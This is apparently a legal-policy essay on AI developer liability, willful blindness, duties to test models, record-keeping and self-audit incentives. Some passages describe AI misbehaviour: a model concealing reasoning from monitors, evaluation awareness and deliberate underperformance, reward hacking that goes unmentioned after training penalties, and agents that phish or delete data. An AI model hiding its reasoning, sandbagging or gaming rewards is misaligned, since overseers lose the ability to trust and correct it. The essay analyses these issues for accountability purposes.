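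The best-known case on this duty is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and a fatal cancer. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers. It held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so they had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products. There was evidence that none of them had tested how their insulation affected the workers who installed it, and the court counted this against them.

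The table shows how these standards apply to the three companies. The last column assumes that a court treats the agent as a product, which is uncertain for software in the United States.

| Company | Believed the flaw was highly probable? | Deliberately avoided confirming it? | Willfully blind? | Treated as knowing under product law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (cancelled its evaluation after a warning) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if reasonable testing would have revealed the flaw |
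| Birch (never budgeted for evaluations) | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if reasonable testing would have revealed the flaw |
| Cedar (knew only that agents in general misbehave) | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, if reasonable testing would have revealed the flaw |

The condition in the last column can be hard to meet. American courts often decline to treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself, so the injured person has to show what a reasonable test would have found. Under a burden-shifting rule, Birch would instead have to prove that reasonable testing would have missed the phishing.

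### Whether chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by claiming that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as people who know. Legal scholars disagree about whether this is true.

Robbins (1990) argues in *The Ostrich Instruction* that deliberate ignorance is closer to recklessness and does not count as knowledge. If that is right, a legislature that wants to punish deliberate ignorance should write recklessness into the statute instead of leaving judges to stretch the meaning of "knowingly".

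Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, thinks the blame for deliberate ignorance depends on the person. A "fox" arranges to be ignorant so that it can do wrong safely, whereas an "ostrich" hides from a painful truth and might have stopped if forced to look. Kennedy cited Luban in his *Global-Tech* dissent and thought it was not obvious whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in court is as bad as one who knowingly presents the lie.

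One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the person would have gone ahead with full knowledge. If Alder would have released its agent even after an evaluation confirmed the engineer's warning, it seems about as culpable as a company that tested its agent, found the flaw and released the agent anyway. If Alder would have fixed the flaw, it seems less culpable. But a court would have trouble establishing what a company would have done with a report it never received, and Alder's managers would testify that they would have fixed the flaw.

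Sarch rejects Luban's approach, and *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* instead bases the comparison on a duty of reasonable investigation. According to *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, Sarch requires that the person foresee a risk, know that they could investigate it without undue harm, breach a duty to inform themselves, and later act recklessly. This test fits AI developers better than a test of hidden motives, because a court can examine which evaluations were available and how much they cost. However, the person must still foresee the risk, so Birch would escape under this theory too.

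Sarch also argues that a company can be culpable when its employees keep one another ignorant. If Alder's head of product hid the engineer's warning from the executive who approved the release, a court could treat the company as knowing about the warning even though the executive did not. Otherwise a large developer could protect itself by dividing information among enough departments.

Simons accepts the willful blindness doctrine in principle but thinks it works badly in practice. He recommends that courts narrow it considerably or, better, stop using it until research shows that it can be applied accurately and consistently. If jurors confuse willful blindness with carelessness, some will convict people who were only negligent.

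The dispute over blame matters less for liability than for criminal punishment. A careless developer can owe compensation without being as blameworthy as one that knew. A legislature that wants developers to test their agents can make them liable for failing to test without deciding how blameworthy they were. Blame is more relevant to punitive damages, which are partly meant to punish.

### Directors who have no reporting system

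Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has a corporate law rule aimed more directly at companies like Birch. It comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, largely over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an adequate system for getting important information to them. Directors can be liable if they don't try, or if they set up a system and then consciously fail to oversee it.

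For years these claims rarely succeeded. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three people in 2015. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report problems, although managers had received several worrying reports. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. The court did not think this showed that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, which was the most important risk for a company that sold only ice cream.

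The shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's directors had no system that would have alerted them to listeria, and did not have to show that they suspected it. If Birch sells only AI agents, a shareholder could likewise argue that its directors needed a system for learning about dangerous behaviour. Directors who set up such a system but ignored its warnings could also be in breach.

But the duty is a weak incentive. The shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and a board with a mediocre reporting system will usually win. Shareholders normally bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its product injured. Shareholders must also have lost something, and a company that harms strangers without paying for it may not have cost its shareholders much.

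A liability statute could avoid these limits by shifting the burden of proof whenever a developer lacks a working system for finding and reporting dangerous behaviour, much as the court did in *Haft* because there was no lifeguard. This would cover all three companies if none of them had such a system. But Alder might escape the rule if it had a good system and cancelled a single evaluation, so the statute would still need a rule about willful blindness.

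### Experiments on people who choose not to know

The case for such a rule depends partly on why people stay ignorant. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* by asking participants to choose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In one version, they knew that A would give another participant $1 and B would give that person $5. About 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

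In the other version, participants did not know how their choice would affect the other person. The payments were equally likely to be the same as before or to be reversed, in which case the more selfish option was also better for the other person. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not (Grossman and Hua, 2025, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*). When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% chose the generous option.

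Some participants might simply have disliked the extra click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this explanation by making everyone open one of two folders, labelled to reveal or not reveal the other person's payments. They also made the choices anonymous even to the experimenters. About half of the participants still chose not to know, and generosity fell from 78% to 22%. But only half of the 54 students made decisions that affected anyone's pay, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

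*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, provides the best overall estimates. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it. However, Grossman and Hua report that the rate of avoidance ranged from 16% to 73% across fourteen studies that used versions of the original game.

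Vu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish. Other experiments suggest that this explains only some of the avoidance. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a version of the game in which a third person received the money that would have gone to the decision-maker. Participants in this version had no selfish reason to avoid the information, but many still did. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, concern about looking selfish, to oneself or to others, explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game.

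tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed 878 people through several versions of the choice. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% stayed ignorant. When they divided it between two charities, 20% did. Even when one option was plainly better for one charity and made no difference to the other, 13% did not check which it was. Only about 21% of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake behaved as if they were looking for an excuse. The others seemed to be inattentive, reluctant to make a difficult trade-off, or selfish whether or not they knew the consequences. These motives are inferences from patterns of choices, so the percentages are rough.

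These experiments are weak evidence about AI developers. The participants were mostly students and online workers deciding alone about a few dollars, with no lawyers, competitors or risk of being sued. A company has more to gain from strategic ignorance than they did, and employs people to think about liability. It may also have safety staff who want to know the truth.

Still, if inattention also causes much of the ignorance in companies, a rule that covers only deliberate avoidance will miss it. The experiments suggest that changing the default could help. Grossman and Hua describe a study in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively, and fewer still when they received the information unless they declined it. A legislature could similarly require an evaluation before every release unless a named executive signed a written reason for skipping it. That signature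 would also make deliberate avoidance much easier to prove.

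## Deciding what counts as having looked

A law that requires an evaluation before every release also has to define what an evaluation is. If any test counts, developers can satisfy the law with a cheap one that finds very little.

### A token test

In the earlier example, an agent has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause $100 million in harm and cost $20 million to fix. Presuming fault against a developer that never looked raises victims' chances of winning from 15% to 70%, which makes a thorough $2 million search cheaper than not looking.

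Now suppose that any test defeats the presumption, and that the developer can buy a $200,000 test that finds the flaw one time in ten. If the test misses the flaw, victims again win only 15% of the time. Counting the test, the fix when it finds the flaw and the damages when it doesn't, the developer's average cost is

$0.2m + 10% × (10% × $20m + 90% × 15% × $100m) = $1.75m.

| What the developer does | Average cost to the developer | Average cost to society |
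|---|---|---|
| No test | $7m | $10m |
| $0.2m test | $1.75m | $9.4m |
| $2m search | $4m | $4m |

The developer chooses the cheap test, which saves society only $600,000 compared with no test, while the thorough search would have saved $6 million. The developer would prefer a $200,000 test that never found anything, which would lower its expected total cost slightly, to $1.7 million. This is because whenever the cheap test finds the flaw, the developer pays $20 million for the fix instead of an expected $15 million in damages.

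A thorough search can be the developer's better choice even if courts miss some token tests. If courts apply the presumption whenever they reject a token test, the developer does better to search thoroughly as long as it expects them to reject such tests more than about 45% of the time.

How often courts reject the cheap test may depend on who has to prove whether it was adequate. If victims have to prove it was inadequate and succeed in three cases out of ten, the cheap test costs the developer $3.2 million, and the developer has no reason to do more. If the developer has to prove it was adequate and fails in eight cases out of ten, the cheap test costs $5.7 million, and the developer pays for the thorough search instead.

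### Scope, rigour and independence

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the bill on catastrophic harm, published a second model bill in July 2026, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which describes adequate testing in some detail. The act would treat the most powerful AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. This would settle a question on which American courts are unsure, according to the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). Unlike the catastrophe bill, the act sets no minimum amount of harm.

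The bill leaves the definition of a defect to each state's existing law, but lists factors for courts to consider. One is whether testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", given the model's abilities and foreseeable uses.

The bill mentions evaluations of whether a model could contribute to death, serious injury, severe psychological harm, large-scale property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. It also mentions specialised tests for any high-risk field in which people will foreseeably use the model. The developer of a phishing agent might defend a test plan that omitted fraud because fraud isn't on the list of harms, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the bill separately calls for red-teaming to look for foreseeable kinds of misuse.

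Rigorous testing requires red-teamers with enough expertise, time and access to the model to find foreseeable failures. Adam Raine's family, who accuse OpenAI of rushing its tests, could rely directly on the requirement of enough time. Developers should also test the controls that let a person stop the model, under realistic conditions as well as in a laboratory. An emergency stop that works in a demonstration may be useless if the model can delete a database before anyone reads the alert.

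Independence is harder to define. The bill calls for "sufficient independence" but does not require outside testers. Even hiring outsiders might not be enough, given the ties Ramakrishnan describes between them and the leading AI companies. A legislature could ask more specific questions, such as whether the testers chose their own methods and whether they could report a bad result without the developer's permission.

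Under the bill, courts would consider the state of the art at the time, but they could still find a model defective if its developer had followed common industry practice and fallen short of the practices in the bill. Complying with a regulation or a voluntary standard would not be a complete defence either. This makes it riskier for developers to run only token tests, since passing a popular benchmark would not guarantee protection from liability. But a careful developer also can't be sure in advance that it has done enough.

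### Testing again after release

Under the bill, developers should retest a model after a significant increase in its capabilities, after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and after a change in how they deploy it. Retesting after a change in deployment matters for agents because a model that was harmless when it could only write text may be dangerous once it can send emails and move money, even if nobody has altered the model itself.

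However, the list does not include inventing a better test. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports, for example, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows, which makes that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Nobody noticed when the model came out because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet.

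Under the bill's testing factors, a developer that left such a model unchanged would have no specific reason to run the new benchmark. The bill's separate provision on monitoring models after release might cover this case, but a legislature could explicitly require developers to retest any model they still supply when an important new method becomes available.

### Who has to prove it

The bill covers testing in detail but does not make developers prove that their testing was adequate. It expressly places the burden of proof on a developer only when the developer blames someone else's modification. The developer must then prove that the modification was substantial and caused the harm. Otherwise, the injured person would normally have to prove the defect, as under existing law. That person would have to show why a test was too shallow, often with the help of an expert who has never had access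 to the model.

The bill does avoid rewarding ignorance when several companies share liability. A court dividing the damages would consider each company's *access* to information about the model's behaviour and risks, and a developer that could have tested its model had that access whether or not it ran the test. If the bill had referred to each company's knowledge instead, a developer could have reduced its share by not testing.

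### A good search that finds nothing

Even a careful search will miss some flaws. Suppose the flaw in the worked example is so subtle that the $2 million search finds it only three times in ten. The search is still worthwhile for society, but only slightly, because it reduces the average cost from $10 million to $9.6 million.

If courts treat every missed flaw as proof of a bad search, victims win 70% of the time whether or not the developer looked. Searching then costs the developer $7.5 million on average, while not searching costs $7 million, so the developer doesn't search. If a good search brings the victims' chances back down to 15%, searching costs $3.65 million. A legislature that wants developers to look for subtle flaws therefore needs courts to judge a search by its methods rather than its result.

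The disadvantage is that most victims of a missed flaw then receive nothing. But the developer doesn't need that much protection, because in this example it will search as long as victims win less than about 63% of the time after a good search. A statute could therefore shift the burden of proof for everyone but make it easier to meet with evidence of a good search, or let a good search reduce the damages without eliminating them.

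The developer also needs a way to show that a search was good even though it found nothing. It could plant known flaws in copies of the model and count how many the same search finds. A search that misses most of the planted flaws is poor evidence that the original model has no flaws.

Even this may not be enough if the model can detect a test, because it may behave well only during the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A court could ask whether a developer had checked for these behaviors before relying on a clean result.

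### Lost records and records that nobody made

A court can judge a search only if there is a record of it. Under the model bill, developers would have to keep records for at least six years after a model's release. These include logs of the model's behaviour, test and red-teaming results, incident reports, and records of who had the authority to shut the model down. If a developer fails to produce the records for the relevant period, the court may draw an adverse inference on any of the bill's factors that the records bear on.

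Judges don't have to draw the inference, which weakens it. Suppose that, when drawn, it has the same effect as the presumption in the original worked example. Not looking is still cheaper than a thorough search if the developer expects judges to draw the inference less than about 45% of the time. The inference also applies only to the factors that bear on whether the model was defective, so the missing records don't help an injured person show that the model caused the harm.

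A developer that never tested its model for fraud has no results to produce, and it might argue that it can't *preserve* a record that never existed. The counterargument is that the bill requires records "sufficient to establish" what testing took place, and allows the inference whenever a developer fails to produce them. A legislature could settle the point by requiring developers to "create and preserve" the records.

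The difference also affects what a court can infer. If a developer lost its results, the court can assume they were bad, but if it never ran the test, the most natural inference is that its testing was inadequate.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already governs lost electronic evidence in federal courts, but it is much narrower. It covers only information that a party should have kept because a lawsuit was under way or expected, that the party lost by failing to take reasonable steps, and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to remedy it. The court can tell jurors to assume that the information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. State courts' rules vary.

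The table compares the two for test results that an injured person asks for within six years of the model's release.

| What happened to the results | Federal Rule 37(e) | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never ran the test | Does not apply | Adverse inference possible, but open to dispute |
| It deleted them before it had reason to expect a lawsuit | Does not apply | Adverse inference possible |
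| It carelessly lost them after it had reason to expect one | Court may cure the harm, but not by assuming the worst | Adverse inference possible |
| It deleted them to keep them from the other side | Adverse inference possible | Adverse inference possible |

Under the federal rule alone, a developer that never tests is legally safer than one that tests and then deletes the results. The European disclosure rules have a similar gap, since they cover only evidence the defendant has. The model bill would narrow this gap by requiring developers to keep records before anyone threatens to sue.

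The bill may also be unfair to some developers at first. It would apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the model came out years earlier. A developer that had no duty to keep its old test results could face an adverse inference for not having them, unless the judge used the discretion the bill allows.

It also asks developers to document any decision to release a model despite a known risk, but does not limit how a victim's lawyer may use that document. Developers therefore still have a reason not to write such decisions down, and the optional inference may not outweigh that reason.

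### Investigations run by lawyers

A developer can also investigate a failure and keep the findings from the victims. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with experts whom a lawyer hires to help. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a victim might obtain an AI agent's raw logs but not the report that explains them.

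Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how these protections affect companies hit by a cyberattack. They held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. Lawyers often run the whole response to an attack, partly because their involvement may keep the investigation confidential.

Having a law firm direct an investigation does not always keep the resulting report from plaintiffs. In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered a theft of data on about 100 million customers. Its law firm directed the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant wrote a report on which defences had failed and what the bank should change. When customers sued, a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, because it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The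 bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the attack and had shared the report with dozens of technical employees.

Many lawyers responded by asking for less in writing. Of the 23 lawyers whose answers Schwarcz and colleagues counted, none always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in a quarter or fewer afterwards.

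Some of the lawyers' other precautions make the investigation worse. Lawyers hire investigators who don't know the client's network, tell them not to recommend improvements, and restrict their contact with the client's staff. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues) also found that lawyers' contractual and communication requirements slow the response.

An AI developer could do the same after its agent broke into a stranger's server. The developer's lawyers might hire a firm that had never worked with the model, ask for a spoken summary, and keep the details from the engineers who train the next version. It could then truthfully say it had investigated, but it would have learned little about how to prevent another break-in.

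The interviews also provide some support for adverse inferences. Several lawyers said they were unlikely to request a report if the client's security had been very poor, and some were more willing if the attack had succeeded despite good security. A missing report is therefore some evidence that a report would have been damaging. It is weaker evidence if the law firm advises every client against written reports, as some firms that handle many attacks do.

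Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. The practices may also be largely American. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the most extreme approach is much less common in the United Kingdom, where lawsuits over data breaches matter less.

Courts rarely let a company withhold tests that it ran before anything went wrong. After a data breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold security audits from the two previous years. The court rejected the attempt because the audits were a normal part of its business, even though lawyers had supervised them. Evaluations of an AI model before release look much more like these audits than like Mandiant's report, so an injured person could probably obtain them.

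If companies feared such disclosure enough, they would cut back on testing before an attack. Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that confidentiality concerns had a significant effect at this stage. This somewhat weakens the worry that AI developers will avoid testing so as not to create evidence. But companies test their security largely to protect themselves, while many of an AI developer's tests mainly protect other people.

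Privilege is less of an obstacle when the developer bears the burden of proof. To prove it looked, a developer must show the court what it did, and courts generally don't let a party rely on the helpful part of a privileged investigation while hiding the rest. The developer might still disclose three reports that found no flaw and withhold a separate one that did. A statute could prevent this by requiring any developer that relies on a search to disclose every search it made for the same danger in the same model.

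### Making failures less visible

A developer can keep every record and still have little evidence of failures if it trains its model in a way that hides them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

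Language about such shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common, according to Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking.

If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. By the end, there were about 126 shortcuts for every original 100, and 46 of them went unmentioned. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant,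 which suggests the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

Google's run offers only an analogy for a law that penalises records of failures, which might likewise produce fewer records instead of fewer failures. Training adjusted the model automatically in response to a score, whereas a company's managers can read a statute, anticipate how courts will apply it and decide to fix the flaw. A statute can also penalise missing records, while the penalty in Google's run did not catch shortcuts that the model left unmentioned. The cybersecurity interviews are better evidence of how companies behave, because they describe what lawyers did after a real court ruling.

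The result bears directly on how a developer might respond to liability. If incriminating passages in a model's reasoning help victims win, the developer has a reason to train the model not to write them. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, but a competitor facing a large lawsuit might do so. A statute could require developers to disclose any training that penalised written reasoning, and courts could give less weight to a search that examined only what the model wrote and not what it did.

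## Rewarding developers who look: discounts, safe harbours and privileges

Legislatures can reward developers that look for failures as well as penalise those that don't. In other fields they have used four main rewards: a discount, which lowers the penalty; immunity, which removes it; a privilege, which keeps a firm's findings out of court; and a find-and-cure defence, which protects a firm that discovers a problem and fixes it. To qualify, a firm may have to search, tell the regulator, repair the fault or merely publish a document. Any of these rewards can also weaken a firm's reason to prevent faults.

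### How a reward can undermine prevention

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new AI agent has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Safer training would cost $1 million and halve that chance. Monitoring the agent after release would cost $2 million and catch the flaw early, reducing the harm from $100 million to $40 million. A developer that monitors and discloses the flaw pays for all the harm. If it doesn't monitor, the victims win only 30% of the time.

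The table shows the developer's average cost under four rules, and the cost to society.

| Rule | Neither precaution | Safer training only | Monitoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $3m | $2.5m | $6m | $5m |
| Half damages if the developer monitors and discloses | $3m | $2.5m | $4m | $4m |
| Immunity if the developer monitors and discloses | $3m | $2.5m | $2m | $3m |
| Victims always win if the developer did not monitor | $10m | $6m | $6m | $5m |
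| Cost to society | $10m | $6m | $6m | $5m |

Under ordinary liability, the developer pays for safer training and doesn't monitor. Halving the damages doesn't change its choice. Immunity makes it monitor, but it then drops the safer training because it no longer pays for the harm that training would prevent. Immunity therefore doesn't reduce society's cost, which is $6 million either way. A smaller discount can't solve this, because monitoring only becomes worthwhile for the developer when the discount exceeds 87.5%, and at that level safer training is no longer worthwhile.

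David Dana's *The Perverse Incentives of Environmental Audit Immunity* (1996) argues against immunity for firms that audit their own compliance with environmental law. A firm that can erase its penalties with an audit has less reason to avoid violations beforehand. Arlen and Kraakman cite Dana on the related problem that firms will spend more on the protected kind of audit and less on other ways of catching violations.

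A legislature can answer this objection by raising the penalty for firms that don't look for failures, instead of lowering it for those that do. In the example, the developer takes both precautions as long as victims of an unmonitored agent win more than 80% of the time. A modest discount can help a little. If developers that monitor and disclose pay a quarter less, that threshold falls to 70%.

### The composite regime

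Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime combines the two approaches. Every firm remains liable for its employees' offences, but the penalty is much lower for a firm that monitors properly, investigates suspicions and reports what it finds.

The lower penalty equals the harm from an offence divided by the chance of detecting it when the firm monitors. In the example of the five employees, monitoring leaves three offences, of which the government detects half on average. If each offence does $1 million of harm, the lower penalty is $2 million per detected offence. A firm that monitors then expects to pay $3 million, which equals the harm its employees still do.

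The higher penalty has to make both monitoring and reporting worthwhile. If monitoring costs $500,000, a firm that monitors pays a total of $3.5 million. A firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay one penalty, so the higher penalty must be at least $3.5 million. It must also deter a firm from hiding an offence it has found. If the government would discover four in five hidden offences, hiding one costs a firm 80% of the higher penalty on average, so the penalty must be at least $2.5 million. A penalty of $3.5 million meets both conditions. Courts needn't calculate it exactly, since setting it too high does little damage as long as they can tell good monitoring from bad.

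A firm that monitors still pays something because monitoring is only one way to reduce harm. For example, employees may break the law because their pay depends on short-term profits, and a court would have trouble writing a rule against that. A firm that pays for the harm has a reason to change how it pays them without being told to. It also has to count the harm when deciding how much to produce. An AI developer that owed nothing once it had run the required tests would have little reason to improve its training data, or to delay a product that was barely worth selling.

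Pure strict liability preserves those reasons, but it discourages monitoring and, as Arlen and Kraakman point out, makes a firm's promises hard to believe. A firm may threaten to investigate every offence, but once an offence has happened, an investigation can't prevent it and may only add to the firm's liability. Employees who understand this won't take the threat seriously. A developer's published promise to investigate incidents has a similar weakness, unless breaking the promise would hurt the developer more than keeping it.

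In many cases Arlen and Kraakman would split the discount between monitoring and reporting. With a single discount for doing everything, a firm that expects to fail one condition may give up on the rest. They would also let a firm that searched in good faith and found nothing keep the full discount. Some rules instead reserve it for firms that report an offence before the government discovers it, which can lead to wasteful monitoring as firms try to find offences first. But under such rules a court needn't work out whether a firm that reported nothing had really found nothing.

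The federal sentencing guidelines for companies follow the same broad plan, but Arlen and Kraakman think the discounts are the wrong size. A large company that reports an offence, cooperates and accepts responsibility might halve its fine. That is worth doing only if the company thinks it has at least an even chance of being caught. The discount should be larger where offences are harder to detect, but the guidelines didn't adjust for this.

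They are more critical of audit privileges, which at least 18 states had adopted by the end of 1996. These laws generally kept environmental audit reports out of civil, criminal and administrative cases, provided the firm promptly reported and corrected the violations it found. A privilege removes one reason not to audit without giving firms a reason to audit. Regulators lose evidence against the individuals responsible and have to spend money discovering what the firm already knows. Because violations are harder to prove, penalties must be higher to deter them, and more firms will be unable to pay. For AI, a privilege could also hide the test results that an injured person needs to shift the burden of proof.

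### The EPA's audit policy

Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, trace the spread of state privilege and immunity laws to cases like Coors, which faced large fines after investigating and disclosing its own illegal emissions. Businesses asked for protection, and the states responded first. Oregon passed a privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, twenty states offered both privilege and immunity, five offered only privilege, and Rhode Island offered only immunity.

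The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a more cautious approach in December 1995, adopting a self-audit policy that reduces fines but doesn't keep audit reports secret. The EPA divides a fine into an economic part, which takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rules, and a "gravity" part, which punishes the firm. A firm that meets all the policy's conditions doesn't pay the gravity part. If it meets all of them except that it found the violation by chance instead of through a systematic audit programme, it gets 75% off the gravity part. It always owes the economic part. Otherwise, as Pfaff and colleagues point out, a factory could turn off its smokestack scrubber every January, "discover" this in November and keep the savings.

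*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) lists nine conditions for the full reduction. The firm must find the violation through an audit or another systematic review that no law or permit requires. It must disclose the violation within 21 days, before an inspection or lawsuit is under way, and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also repair any damage, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the EPA. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm or created an imminent danger.

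The EPA has since made the terms somewhat easier. In 2000 it lengthened the time for disclosure from ten days to 21, and in 2008 it added more generous terms for companies that had recently bought a facility. The reductions have also been reliable. Stafford found that 97% of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 with data on penalties led to a complete waiver, although only 70% of disclosures had such data.

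Because the EPA's policy excludes serious harm, it mostly rewards firms for finding problems before they hurt anyone. A lawsuit for damages begins after someone is hurt, so the policy is a closer model for an AI regulator that fines developers than for a court that compensates victims.

### What firms disclosed

Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that firms disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those in the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of those in ordinary cases. The disclosed violations also seem to have been less serious. The average fine, before any reduction under the policy, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in ordinary court cases.

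The EPA publicised an early success involving 600 violations, 511 of which were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. GTE avoided a gravity fine of $2.38 million and paid an economic fine of $52,264.

The way the EPA divides fines may explain why firms disclosed so much paperwork. If the gravity part is a share *x* of the fine, and the EPA would otherwise detect the violation with probability *p*, disclosing is cheaper when

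*x* > 1 − *p*.

The gravity part was about 98% of GTE's potential fine, so disclosure made sense if GTE thought it had even a 3% chance of being caught. Firms that pollute illegally have often saved much more money by doing so, so the EPA can forgive a smaller share of their fines. Pfaff and colleagues also suggest that some firms may disclose trivial violations to distract the EPA from serious ones. They had too little data to tell which explanation was right.

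Some of this pattern comes from the policy itself, which excludes the most harmful violations. A firm might also find a leak and repair it without telling anyone, and the EPA's records wouldn't show the good its audit did. The study is therefore better evidence about what firms disclose than about what they look for. An AI regulator that offered the same terms should still expect to hear more about late reports and missing documents than about dangerous models.

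### Whether the firms behaved better afterwards

Firms that disclosed violations had better records afterwards. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had similar inspection and violation records, for a total sample of 19,986. After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer inspections than their matches. The reduction was 27% for facilities with no recent violations, but there was no clear reduction for those with poor records.

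Toffel and Short also report that inspections were more than twice as likely to find no violations after a facility disclosed. This must refer to the odds, because about 85% of all inspections were clean. Doubling the odds would raise an 85% rate to about 92%, which is a worthwhile improvement but smaller than "twice as likely" suggests.

Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may simply have been more lenient with firms that had disclosed violations. Firms that chose to disclose may also have already decided to improve. In earlier research, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected, prosecuted or targeted them. A discount would probably attract few disclosures from AI developers unless they thought someone else might find the failures first.

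Evidence on the policy's overall effect is less encouraging. Stafford's 2005 study of compliance with hazardous waste rules found no significant effect from the federal policy, although state audit laws may have reduced violations. Too few facilities may have used the policy for it to have much effect. In 2005, about 1,500 facilities disclosed violations, out of about 1.1 million that the EPA regulated and 21,000 that it inspected.

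In Stafford's 2008 model, a reward for disclosure could also do harm. Regulators inspect firms with bad records more often, and firms can commit both accidental and deliberate violations. If disclosing an accidental violation leads to fewer inspections, a firm may look harder for such violations, but it may also find deliberate ones safer. Similarly, an AI developer that earned a regulator's trust by reporting small bugs might face less scrutiny of a decision to skip an expensive safeguard.

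Studies disagree on whether auditing itself improves compliance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012) describe two of them in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. Their earlier study of hazardous waste producers in Michigan found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance. Khanna and Widyawati (2011) found that facilities complied better with clean air law in the same period if their parent companies, all in the S&P 500 index of large firms, had audit programmes. The studies differ in the type of pollution, the period and whether they measured audits at the facility or the parent company.

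Evans and colleagues then tested whether it mattered who decided to audit. Of 171 companies with several facilities in Michigan, about 90% had audited either all of them or none, which suggests that headquarters made many of the decisions. The estimated effect of auditing on compliance changed when they accounted for how companies made these decisions. Researchers studying AI developers could make a similar mistake if they treated each model's tests as a separate choice when the company had set one policy for all its models.

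To qualify for immunity under Michigan's law, a firm had to notify the state before it began an audit. These notices gave the researchers a record of which firms had looked, including those that found nothing. AI legislation could copy the notice requirement, which would also make it harder for developers to hide searches with unfavourable results.

### Immunity and secrecy compared

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, provide the most direct test of how different rewards affect harm. They compared toxic emissions across states and 93 industries from 1989 to 2003, using 22,408 observations. They controlled for lasting differences between each state's industries and for changes over time that were common to every state.

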